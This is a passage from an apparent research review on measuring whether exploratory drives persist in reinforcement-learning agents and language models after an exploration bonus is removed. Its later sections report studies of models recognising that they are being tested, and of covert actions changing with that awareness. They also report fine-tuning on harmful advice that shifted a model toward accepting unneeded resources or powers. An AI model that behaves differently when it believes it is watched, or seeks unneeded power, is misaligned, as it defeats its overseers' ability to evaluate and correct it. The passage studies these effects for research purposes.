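where A₁ to A_M are actions drawn from the policy and μ(A) is the value of an action. The average E covers both the random choice of actions and the agent's uncertainty about their values.

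In their simplest example, one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0. Arm 1 is the good one with probability 0.75. If the policy picks arm 1 with probability p, its score is

J = 0.75 · (1 − (1 − p)^M) + 0.25 · (1 − p^M)

With one try, the best policy always picks arm 1 and scores 0.75. With two tries, always picking arm 1 still scores 0.75, because repeating a bad choice gains nothing. The best policy instead picks arm 1 75% of the time and scores about 0.81. With three tries, it picks arm 1 about 63% of the time and scores 0.90.

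ReMax also responds to the size of the largest possible reward. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 2, and the other gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. With two tries, the best policy under the formula picks the risky arm about 31% of the time. If the risky arm had the same average but could never give more than 2, the best policy would never pick it.

Nishimori and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and let M take fractional values. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it outperformed a standard algorithm with a bonus for randomness, and its policy stayed more random. The best values of M were between 1.2 and 1.4 tries. On Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it was competitive with a tuned version of the standard algorithm.

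An agent trained this way explores by randomising, so its exploration should drop sharply if the experimenter makes it always take its most probable action. In the two-arm example, the agent would then never try arm 0. The method also complicates the choice of a control, because an agent trained on the best of several attempts has an incentive to vary its behaviour even without a bonus. Nishimori and colleagues point out that recent methods for training language models to reason use similar objectives, so a never-bonus control for a language model should be trained on the average result of its attempts.

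### The price test

One way to separate novelty-seeking from instrumental exploration is to calculate how much reward the information is worth and see whether the agent gives up more than that to get it. Suppose an agent chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 per pull. The known arm gives 1 half the time. The unknown arm's probability of giving 1 has a uniform prior, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

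With two pulls, an agent that tries the unknown arm first has an even chance of a payout. If the arm pays, the agent's best estimate of its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so it should pull the same arm again. If the arm doesn't pay, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent should switch to the known arm. The expected totals are

unknown arm first: 1/2 + (1/2 · 2/3) + (1/2 · 1/2) ≈ 1.083

known arm first: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

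A reward-maximising agent should therefore give up at most 0.083 in reward to try the unknown arm. With only one pull, it should give up nothing, because both arms yield 0.5 on average and it can't use the information in a later choice.

The highest reasonable price rises with the number of pulls. If the agent has to accept or refuse the unknown arm at the start, that price is 0.167 for three pulls and 0.258 for four. The offer has to expire, because an agent with three pulls that can wait will pay only 0.083 to try the arm now rather than one pull later. The agent should also pay only once, because having to pay at every pull of the unknown arm would lower the highest reasonable price for two pulls to about 0.056.

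The experimenter can measure the price by varying the fee between trials, clearing the agent's memory each time, and finding the fee at which the agent accepts half of the offers. An agent that accepts fees up to 0.20 with two pulls is paying more than the information is worth. This suggests novelty-seeking, but the agent may instead have misjudged the horizon or the odds. If it acts as though it had four pulls, 0.20 is a reasonable price. If it expects the unknown arm to pay out 70% of the time, it should pay 0.20 even for a single pull.

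Another arm can help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter lets the agent become familiar with the arm's appearance, then signals that its probability of reward has been redrawn. This arm is now as uncertain as the unfamiliar one, so information about either is worth the same. If the agent gives up 0.20 in reward to try the unfamiliar arm but only 0.08 to try the familiar one, the 0.12 difference is evidence that unfamiliarity itself attracts it. If it gives up 0.20 for both, it has probably misjudged the horizon or the odds, or it is attracted to uncertainty.

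Another useful control is an agent trained on task reward alone. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on thousands of short two-armed bandits, without a bonus. The networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the best possible strategy. But comparing total rewards is too coarse to show how much immediate reward the networks would give up to explore. An agent that gives up 0.09 when the limit, the most that exploring is worth, is 0.083 loses only 0.007 overall, so the control needs the same test of how much it will give up. If its training discounted later rewards, the limit for two pulls is lower. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.083 = 0.075.

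*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* reports an experiment in which about 17% of participants were willing to pay for information about a school that had no chance of admitting them. Those participants also tended to pay more for useful information, and their prices were further from the theoretical prediction. A persistence experiment should therefore offer agents both worthless and useful information, and report how many separate training runs produced agents that gave up more reward than the information was worth.

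When an agent gives up little reward to try an unfamiliar option, the result is harder to interpret, because uncertainty can repel as well as attract. In *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012) found evidence that people are drawn to the unknown because it may hold new rewards, but also avoid it because it may be dangerous. An agent in which these tendencies cancel out would give up about the right amount of reward for the wrong reasons. Testing in an environment where unfamiliar options have never caused a loss reduces this problem.

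### Unlearnable noise

The experimenter can put a display of random patterns in one room and a display with a learnable sequence in another, then measure how long the agent stays in each. An agent that explores instrumentally should leave both rooms once it knows that neither display affects its reward. An agent that seeks learnable material should prefer the sequence until it has learned it.

An agent that keeps watching noise after its bonus is removed may have learned to do so from a particular kind of bonus. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) compares a bonus for errors in predicting observations with a bonus for how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about hidden states. Agents with the first bonus could get stuck watching noise, while agents with the second were more resistant. An experimenter could train separate agents on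 each bonus and then remove it. If only the prediction-error agents still watch noise, the type of bonus has had a lasting effect on their behaviour.

However, an agent that prefers noise may still be seeking reward. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* studied people who searched for rewards in an environment with a highly random part. They kept returning to that part when they expected a better reward than they had already found. Lowering their expectations reduced the attraction but did not remove it, even when there was no better reward to find. Novelty-seeking explained their choices better than seeking surprise or information did.

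The same manipulation would work for artificial agents. In one condition, the agent has reason to expect a better reward somewhere, and in the other it has already received the highest reward available and has no reason to expect a better one. The time it spends with the noise in the second condition is harder to attribute to instrumental exploration.

### Repeated exposure

Interest in a particular object should fade as the object becomes familiar. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) argue that curiosity about a particular piece of information should end when the learner obtains it. Their example is a reader who finishes a good book and goes back to the shop for a different one.

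An experimenter can test whether novelty drives the agent's exploration by placing it near object A ten times, then near an unfamiliar object, B, and finally near A again. Neither object affects reward. The return to A matters because the agent may become less active for reasons unrelated to novelty, such as a long context disrupting its behaviour.

| What guides the agent | Repeated visits to A | First visit to B | Return to A |
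|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty-seeking | Interaction declines | Rises again | Low |
| Instrumental exploration | Declines once A proves useless | Rises only if B might be useful | Low |
| Habit of handling objects | Stays high | High | High |
| Leftover randomness | Stays near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| General loss of activity | Declines | Stays low | Low |

*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) defines novelty relative to everything an agent has encountered in the current session, so the agent must infer from its history which kinds of behaviour it has exhausted. The experimenter should therefore run the sequence with memory intact throughout, as in the two-arm maze test, then repeat it with memory cleared between visits. If interaction with A declines even without memory, something in the environment has changed.

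Experimenters can also give the agent the same information another way and see whether it still explores. Suppose an agent regularly opens boxes. If the experimenter replaces the lids with glass and the agent stops opening them, it was probably opening them to see what was inside. If it continues, it may have learned a habit of opening boxes, or opening them may cause other changes that it treats as new. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* uses similar logic in human experiments. People who seek learning progress should leave a stimulus when they can learn nothing more from it, whereas people who explore at random have no such reason to leave.

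### Familiar and unfamiliar options with equal rewards

The most direct test offers a familiar and an unfamiliar option with equal rewards. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, participants chose among pictures, some of which they had seen beforehand. The model that best described their choices gave unfamiliar pictures a higher starting value, as though novelty itself carried a small bonus.

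Giving two options equal rewards does not rule out instrumental exploration, because the agent may not know that the rewards are equal. If it has less evidence about the unfamiliar option, choosing that option could still be instrumental. One solution is to show the agent only one option many times without reward, then let it sample both equally often with identical results. The two options then differ in familiarity but not in the evidence about their value. The experimenter can also make the next choice the last one, so that the agent cannot use anything it learns from it.

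*Novelty is not surprise* also distinguishes novelty from uncertainty. If a person already knows which door leads to an unvisited room, going through it takes them somewhere new without resolving any uncertainty about where it leads. In the study's sequential task, novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than random exploration, optimistic starting values or a preference for surprise and uncertainty. An experimenter could give an artificial agent the same choice by providing a complete and reliable map with some rooms marked as visited. The agent's choice of rooms would show whether it prefers unvisited places even when it knows how to reach all of them.

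In tests of language models, the names of the options can distort the result. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that labels with informative meanings made models explore less and rely more on the option that sounded best. This helped when the labels matched the rewards and severely harmed performance when they did not. A label such as "unknown path" could also encourage or discourage exploration. Using meaningless labels and swapping them between the options from run to run would separate the effect of wording from that of familiarity.

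### Devaluation and habit

Psychologists distinguish a goal-directed action, which an animal performs for its outcome, from a habit, which it performs regardless of the outcome's current value. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that enough repetition can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Researchers can tell the two apart by reducing the outcome's value and checking whether the animal performs the action less.

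In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave all the rats pellets and injections that caused illness. One group became ill after eating the pellets and developed an aversion to them. The other group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again but received no pellets, those with the aversion pressed less. They could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so they must have pressed less because they knew what the lever produced.

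A 2026 study, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, compares each mouse with itself across two tests. Before one test, the mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had earned by pressing a lever, and before the other it received a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour. They had drunk similar amounts before both tests, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

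For an artificial agent, the experimenter could hide red tokens behind doors and blue tokens in boxes, and give the same reward for each. Once the agent has learned to find both, the experimenter hands it tokens directly, but red tokens no longer earn anything. The agent then explores a new building without tokens or rewards. If it had been opening doors to find red tokens, it should now open fewer doors but as many boxes as before. If it opens as many doors as before, habit is a likely explanation, though novelty-seeking would produce the same result. Letting the agent explore the building repeatedly can distinguish the two, because a habit, unlike novelty-seeking, should not weaken as the doors become familiar.

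The devaluation test works only if the agent has registered the change in value, which the experimenter can check by offering red and blue tokens side by side. A frozen policy without memory will fail this check because it can't learn that red tokens have lost their value, so its continued search for them wouldn't show whether it searches out of habit. Removing an intrinsic bonus is not a devaluation test, because an agent that doesn't observe the bonus can't register the change without further training, which could cause forgetting.

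Changing the effects of actions can expose a different kind of routine. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh et al., 2020) distinguishes knowledge of what to achieve, which a reward function can store, from knowledge of how to behave, which a policy stores. The learned reward functions guided exploration, and they transferred to new agents and altered environments better than copied policies did. If an agent with memory explores well until the experimenter swaps "left" and "right", then recovers after a few steps, it has learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. If it keeps walking into walls, the cause may be a rigid habit or a general inability to adapt, so the experimenter needs to make the same swap in a non-exploratory task to help tell them apart.

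### Free-choice experiments

Psychologists have also tested what happens to an activity after they stop paying people to do it. *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (Deci, 1971) reports three such experiments, and *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes their designs.

In the first experiment, 24 people assembled three-dimensional puzzle pieces into given shapes over three sessions. In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do something else. Deci recorded how many seconds they spent on the puzzles while they believed nobody was watching. In the second session, one group received $1 for each puzzle solved, and the control group received nothing.

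Interest fell in both groups between the first and last sessions, but it fell further among people who had been paid. The difference was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues call the experiment underpowered. Persistence experiments also need a control group, because interest can fall even when no reward is removed, as it did in the control group here.

The second experiment compared two teams of four headline writers at a student newspaper. One team received $0.50 per headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team's speed hardly improved, while the unpaid team kept getting faster. In the third experiment, Deci replaced money with praise in the puzzle task. Interest held steady among people who received praise and declined in the control group.

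Structural Learning's *Overjustification Effect* describes a related experiment by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) with 51 preschool children who already liked drawing. Some agreed to draw for an award, some received an unexpected award afterwards, and some received none. In later free play, the children who had drawn for an expected award spent less time drawing than the others. The unexpected award is a useful control because it separates the effect of receiving an award from the effect of working for one.

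Researchers later disagreed about the size of the effect. Cameron and Pierce concluded in a 1994 meta-analysis that it was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) and found that rewards reduced free-choice interest by 0.40 standard deviations when people earned them for taking part, 0.36 for finishing and 0.28 for doing well. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of 0.40 means that about 66% of unrewarded people would show more interest than the average rewarded person. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they argue that Cameron and Pierce's meta-analysis was seriously flawed. They were defending an effect that Deci had discovered, so their assessment is not independent.

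The analogy with intrinsic bonuses fails in an important respect, because these experiments added an external reward to an interest that people already had, then took the reward away. In reinforcement learning, the bonus usually creates the interest. Despite its name, an intrinsic bonus is more like the dollar Deci paid his participants than like their enjoyment of puzzles, because it also comes from outside.

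A closer analogue would start with a language model that already explores without being asked. The experimenter could train one copy with a bonus for exploring and another without it, stop the bonus, and let both choose among several unrewarded activities. If the first copy then explored less than the second, the result would resemble the psychological effect, but it could have a much simpler cause. Many algorithms update an agent using the difference between the reward it receives and the reward a critic predicted. If the critic still predicts a bonus of 1 and the agent now receives 0, the error of −1 makes the exploratory action less likely. This could push exploration below the second copy's level until the critic's predictions adjust, without any change that corresponds to a person's feeling of being controlled.

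The free-choice period is still worth copying because it measures what participants do when they can choose among several unrewarded activities or stop. Many agent tests offer no alternative activities, so an agent that explores because it has nothing else to do appears curious.

### Evidence from inside the network

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether an agent uses a record of where it has been. Researchers can look for one in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs), then change those numbers to see whether exploration changes.

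Several studies have found relevant information in activations. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) trained agents without vision to reach given locations, and they succeeded 95.1% of the time in new environments. The researchers could reconstruct detailed maps of open space from the agents' memories. When they transplanted one agent's memory into a second agent, the second navigated the same route much better, so the memory contained information another agent could use.

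Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, came closer to erasing a signal related to exploration. They used *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. For each element e, they computed an uncertainty value

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of trials so far and t is how often the player has chosen that element. U is high for elements the player has rarely used. In Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as separate units. One unit in the second layer had a correlation of 0.73 with U.

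Setting that unit to zero made most of the model's moves invalid, leaving too few valid moves to analyse. The unit evidently mattered for playing the game at all, so removing it could not show whether the model uses uncertainty to explore. The same test worked better on a unit related to empowerment, which here means how many further discoveries an element makes possible. Setting this unit to zero reduced the model's already weak preference for elements with high empowerment.

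Adding to activations may be less disruptive than deleting from them. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) identifies a direction in activation space that precedes a switch from one cluster of related ideas to another. Pushing activations along this direction changed how often models switched, compared with adding random noise. It increased switching more consistently than it reduced it, and the effect's size depended on the model and layer. However, the models were switching between ideas rather than places or files, and no intrinsic bonus had been removed.

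None of these studies located visit history in an agent after removing its bonus and then erased it to see whether exploration stopped. An experiment that did so could use the following steps:

1. Run the bonus-trained agent and the never-bonus control through many mazes, and record their activations along with which rooms they have visited.
2. Train a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the agent has visited the room ahead. Do the same with an untrained network.
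3. Find the direction v in activation space that the probe relies on, scaled to length 1, and erase it from the activations h at every step: h′ = h − (h · v)v.
4. Measure visits to new rooms before and after the erasure, and repeat the test with random directions that carry a similar amount of activity.
5. Train a new probe on the changed activations to check that the information has gone.

The untrained network matters because a network with memory can retain information about past inputs without having learned to use it. Mikulik and colleagues often found little difference between trained and untrained bandit agents in how well their internal states matched those of the ideal strategy. They suspect that even random connections preserve enough of this information to produce a match. A successful probe therefore shows only that the visit history can be recovered from the network's internal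 state.

The experimenter has to repeat the erasure at every step, and in every later layer of a language model, because the network may recompute the history from its context. The experimenter should also test an unrelated skill, such as reaching a visible goal. If the agent loses that skill too, the result will be as uninformative as the invalid moves in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

Swapping memories between agents is a less disruptive alternative. Two copies of an agent start in a maze with two arms, and each visits a different arm. The experimenter then returns both to the start and swaps their memories. An agent that uses its visit history to find new places should go back into the arm it visited, because its new memory contains a visit to the other one. Swapping memories between two copies that visited the same arm would show how much the swap itself disturbs their choices.

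Exploration that depends on visit history is evidence against leftover randomness and simple habits, but it doesn't separate novelty-seeking from instrumental exploration, since both benefit from a record of visited places. A second probe could look for the agent's estimate of future task reward. Erasing that estimate should reduce instrumental exploration and leave novelty-seeking largely intact, provided that the network stores the two signals separately. The altered agent could then be tested again on whether it gives up reward to try an unfamiliar arm with one pull left. If it still does, expected task reward is unlikely to be the reason.

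## What a result can and cannot establish

The number of times researchers trained each kind of agent is one of the first things to check in a persistence experiment. A study can report thousands of test episodes but depend on only three training runs, which are too few to show much about how a bonus affects agents after it is removed.

### Counting training runs

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning algorithm to a subspecies of rat and each agent it produces to a single animal. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and their early actions lead to different experience. Timing one rat in a maze a thousand times would reveal a lot about that rat but little about its subspecies, and a thousand episodes from one trained agent likewise describe only that agent. Supporting a claim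 about what a bonus does to agents in general requires several independent training runs, each with its own random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance events in training.

Counting repeated observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. To avoid it, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number before computing any statistics.

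In the invented grid example, agents visited 46 cells on average after the bonus was gone, and the never-bonus control visited 40. Suppose there were n runs in each arm, and the runs within an arm had a standard deviation of 8 cells. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

(46 − 40) ± t · 8 · √(2/n)

where t is 2.10 for 10 runs per arm and 1.99 for 40. With 10 runs, the interval is about −1.5 to 13.5 cells. It includes zero, but also a difference of 13 cells, which would be a third of the 40 cells that the bonus adds while it is on. The result therefore shows neither persistence nor its absence. With 40 runs and the same averages, the interval is about 2.4 to 9.6, which is good evidence that some of the effect persists.

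If the researchers had tested each agent in 100 episodes and counted every episode as a separate data point, the interval could have shrunk to between 5.3 and 6.7. It would look very precise, but it would still depend on 10 agents per arm.

More testing does reduce one source of noise. The variance of an arm's average is roughly

(σ²_run + σ²_test / m) / n

where σ²_run is the variance between training runs, σ²_test is the variance between episodes of the same agent, and m is the number of episodes per agent. A standard deviation of 8 corresponds to a variance of 64. If 55 of that comes from training and 9 from testing, four times as many episodes would reduce the 9 to 2.25, but the standard deviation would fall only to about 7.6. Only more training runs can reduce the rest.

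Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these sources separately by training 60 small gridworld agents and retesting each one three times. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success. With only a yes/no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task, detecting the same difference would have taken about a hundred pairs, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was evaluation noise. A study that only classifies each run as "still exploring" or "not exploring" may lose information in the same way.

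Small samples can also produce differences between identical methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their random seeds, split into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). Bootstrapping, which resamples the runs to compute an interval, does not solve the problem. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that bootstrapped intervals for comparisons across several environments need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

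If a claim is about one particular model, such as a released language model, the independent units are the test environments or questions, not training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked 60 of his questions in six wordings each but counted each question as one unit. Similarly, renaming the files in a folder tree does not create a second independent environment.

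### When a study finds no difference

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real difference. A non-significant result means the data would not be very surprising in that case, which can easily happen even when a difference exists. If the true difference in the grid example is 6 cells, a study with 10 runs per arm will give a non-significant result almost two times in three. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate such error rates before an experiment.

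To support the claim that a drive is gone, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

1. Before the experiment, choose the smallest difference that would matter. In the grid example this could be 4 cells, a tenth of the bonus's effect.
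2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of +4 cells or more.
3. Test whether they rule out a true difference of −4 cells or less.

If the data rule out both a difference of −4 or less and a difference of 4 or more, the arms are practically equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −4 and 4. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate.

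The table applies this margin to several possible results, all with a standard deviation of 8.

| Observed difference | Runs per arm | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cells | 10 | −1.5 to 13.5 | −0.2 to 12.2 | Undecided |
| 6 cells | 40 | 2.4 to 9.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | Some of the effect persists, but it may be too little to matter |
| 1 cell | 10 | −6.5 to 8.5 | −5.2 to 7.2 | Undecided |
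| 1 cell | 70 | −1.7 to 3.7 | −1.2 to 3.2 | Practically equivalent |
| 2 cells | 200 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 3.3 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives a formula for the number of runs per arm when the true difference is zero:

n = 2 · (z_α + z_β/2)² / d²

where d is the margin divided by the standard deviation. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. Here d = 4/8 = 0.5, so n is about 69, or 70 by an exact calculation. With only 10 runs per arm, the 90% interval extends 6.2 cells to either side of the observed difference, so the arms could not pass even if their averages were identical.

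Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined an experiment that had tried to show two training methods equivalent from two runs each. It had about a 3% chance of succeeding, and an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method. They also found that planners who take the variance from a small pilot often end up with too few runs, and that using an upper confidence bound on that variance helps. For example, if five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 8 cells, the 80% upper bound on that standard deviation is about 12.5 cells, which raises the required number of runs from 70 to about 170 per arm.

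The equivalence margin needs a justification, because almost any two arms are equivalent if the margin is wide enough. If the researchers chose the margin after seeing the data, readers should use the interval to judge for themselves which differences between the arms it rules out.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

Persistence studies can support claims of very different strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

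| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration remains | More coverage than a random policy after the removal | The agent would have explored anyway |
| The bonus or scaffold caused what remains | More coverage than a matched control that never had it | Training taught routes that work only in familiar places |
| The effect generalises | The same advantage across several new environments that the researchers chose in advance | The agent is searching for reward |
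| What remains is not instrumental | An advantage that survives when the agent has learned that information cannot raise its reward | Habit, randomness or an attraction to uncertainty |
| The agent seeks novelty for its own sake | A preference for unfamiliar options when reward and uncertainty are equal, which fades as each option becomes familiar | Another internal process that leads to the same choices |

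The never-bonus control in the grid example could easily meet the standard for the weakest claim, that exploration is present. If a random policy visits 30 cells, the control meets that standard by visiting 40, even though it never received a bonus. The causal claim covers only the 6 cells by which the other arm exceeds the control, and it depends on how closely the control matches that arm.

Showing that a result generalises requires many environments as well as many runs. Suppose researchers test 40 agents per arm in five new mazes and find average advantages of 14, 9, 6, 1 and 0 cells. The mean is 6, but the 95% interval across mazes is about −1.2 to 13.2. The agents clearly explore more in some of these mazes, but five mazes are too few to support a claim about new mazes in general. Training more agents would not help much. Knopov and Shvai point out that when runs share a test set, an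 advantage specific to that set does not show up in the variation between runs, and adding runs does not reduce it.

Researchers can also weaken the evidence by adjusting their analysis to the test environments. Reveron-Fonseca guarded against this by setting aside 64 maps and opening them only once, after finalizing the main analysis.

To show that some exploration is not instrumental, researchers must find that the agent explores more than the control when information is worthless. The stronger claim, that none of it is instrumental, also requires showing that making information useful does not increase exploration. Showing no difference requires an equivalence test. Both claims require that the agent had registered that the information was worthless.

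The strongest claim depends on several probes, and researchers have to decide beforehand how to combine them. If one positive result out of five is enough, independent tests with a 5% false-positive rate will produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. If all five have to be positive, false alarms are rare, but a true novelty-seeker would pass only about a third of the time, assuming each test has an 80% chance of detecting its effect. A study designed to establish the causal claim will therefore usually be too small to establish novelty-seeking.

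### Different causes of the same behaviour

Even in a carefully controlled comparison, a large difference can have an unexpected cause. In Reveron-Fonseca's main comparison, agents had 32 steps to find a red ball in a small grid and could see only the area in front of them. An agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. The obvious explanation was that the agent with memory remembered where it had looked.

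Reveron-Fonseca then built a memoryless agent of the same size and gave it the current step number. On the new maps, its success rate was within 3.3 percentage points of the rate for the agent with memory. Most of the apparent benefit of memory came from tracking the step number, which mattered because episodes ended at a fixed limit and earlier success earned more reward.

A bonus-trained agent could also outperform its control because it learned to keep track of time and move faster towards the end of an episode, which would raise coverage without any preference for unfamiliar places. Researchers can test this explanation by giving the control the step number too, but behavioural tests can only rule out explanations that somebody has proposed.

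### How far a negative result extends

Kaplan's experiment shows how much a well-measured negative result can miss. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, each on 6,000 answers to medical questions. For one copy, three-quarters of the answers were subtly harmful, and for the control, all were correct. He then asked both models whether they would accept resources or powers that their tasks did not require. With step-by-step reasoning on, the 90% interval for the difference between them lay within 3 percentage points of zero.

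With reasoning switched off, the same weights had a rate of acceptable answers 30 percentage points lower than the control. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid around four-fifths of the difference. This may be partly because reasoning raised both versions' scores close to the maximum, leaving little room for a difference to appear.

Kaplan measured self-interested answers, not exploration, and tested only two small models. But the same thing could happen in a persistence experiment, where an agent might open no unfamiliar files when it has a clear task and plenty of time to reason, yet open many when its task is vague or its reasoning budget is short. Researchers who report a negative result should therefore state the model's settings, the instructions, the length of the test and the environments. For example, a study can support the claim that there was no difference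 of more than 4 cells in its ten mazes over 500 steps, but not the claim that the drive is gone, because that includes situations nobody has tested.

### What pretraining leaves in a language model

Researchers can train a small reinforcement-learning agent as a control that has never received an exploration bonus or seen another agent explore. Language models have no clean equivalent, because their pretraining text is full of examples of curiosity, including detective stories, travel writing, scientific papers and records of programmers looking through unfamiliar folders. Removing the word "explore" from this text would leave most of these examples in place.

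Amayuelas and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake knowledge from pretraining for something an agent has learned from its environment. Researchers can make the same mistake about exploratory behaviour. Comparing two copies of a model after different final stages of training shows what the last stage added, but not how the model would behave if it had never read about exploration.

The comparison also needs a copy that went through similar training without the exploratory content, because fine-tuning has side effects. In Kaplan's study, training Qwen on correct medical advice alone lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. If he had compared the model trained on harmful advice with only the unmodified model, he would have attributed part of this drop to the harmful advice.

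One partial solution would be to train small language models from scratch on text filtered to remove as much exploratory behaviour as possible. The filter would miss some of it and remove other useful material, so these control models would differ from ordinary ones in more than their exposure to exploratory behaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in an experiment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to decide whether records of conversations and agent sessions came from tests or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest within each of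 the three commercial families.

These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's activations.

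The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which similar changes had little or no effect on the answers.

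A model that recognises an exploration test might explore more, to look for hidden checks, or keep strictly to the task because it expects someone to grade its conduct. A control arm removes this problem only if the models in both arms recognise the test equally often and respond in the same way. They may not, because training can change how often a model mentions being tested. Kaplan's medical versions mentioned it for 11% to 15% of questions, and a version trained on risky financial advice did so for 34%.

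Researchers can have separate models rate how test-like each environment looks, then compare the ratings with how much the tested model explored. Kaplan made a similar comparison for his 30 questions about self-interest and found almost no correlation between how test-like a question looked and how far the answers had shifted. He notes that this doesn't rule out an effect, since nearly all his questions looked like tests. A persistence experiment should therefore include some environments that resemble ordinary work as closely as possible.

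### From gridworlds to large models

Much of the clearest evidence about bonuses comes from small gridworlds, where researchers can do many runs and count every state. Reveron-Fonseca's larger network had 11,367 adjustable weights, while Qwen3.5-9B has about 800,000 times as many.

Language-model agents differ from gridworld agents in more than size. As Amayuelas and colleagues point out, researchers designed the classic curiosity methods for agents that begin without knowledge and choose from a fixed list of actions. A language-model agent begins with a great deal of knowledge and can write any command. The bonus would therefore strengthen or weaken exploratory behaviour that already exists in a language model, whereas in a gridworld it may be the only source of that behaviour.

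Results can also change with scale among models of the same general kind. Kaplan cites earlier work in which harmful fine-tuning had much weaker effects on a model with 8 billion weights than on one with 32 billion. A gridworld experiment can show that an exploratory tendency can persist after a bonus is removed, and it can help researchers find flaws in a test before they run a larger one, but it can't be used to estimate the retention ratio of a large model. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would at least show whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale.

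### Curiosity as computation or as behaviour

Suppose a study meets every standard in the table of claims. Amayuelas and colleagues would still not call the agent curious, because they define curiosity by what a system computes instead of how it behaves. In their account, a curious agent

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions,
- improves those predictions from what it observes during the current episode,
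- chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve, and
- keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

For open-ended curiosity, it must also decide for itself what to investigate.

Researchers can check these conditions directly when a system has separate, visible components for prediction and action. In a large neural network, any such computation would be hidden among the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues hold that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in these opaque systems, which leaves open whether it exists. They propose behavioural tests as a starting point. To test the last condition, for example, an experimenter clears the agent's context but keeps its saved state, then checks whether its predictions are still accurate. The predictions should get worse if the experimenter also erases the saved state. Passing the tests would show that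 the system behaves as the definition requires, but not where or how it makes its predictions.

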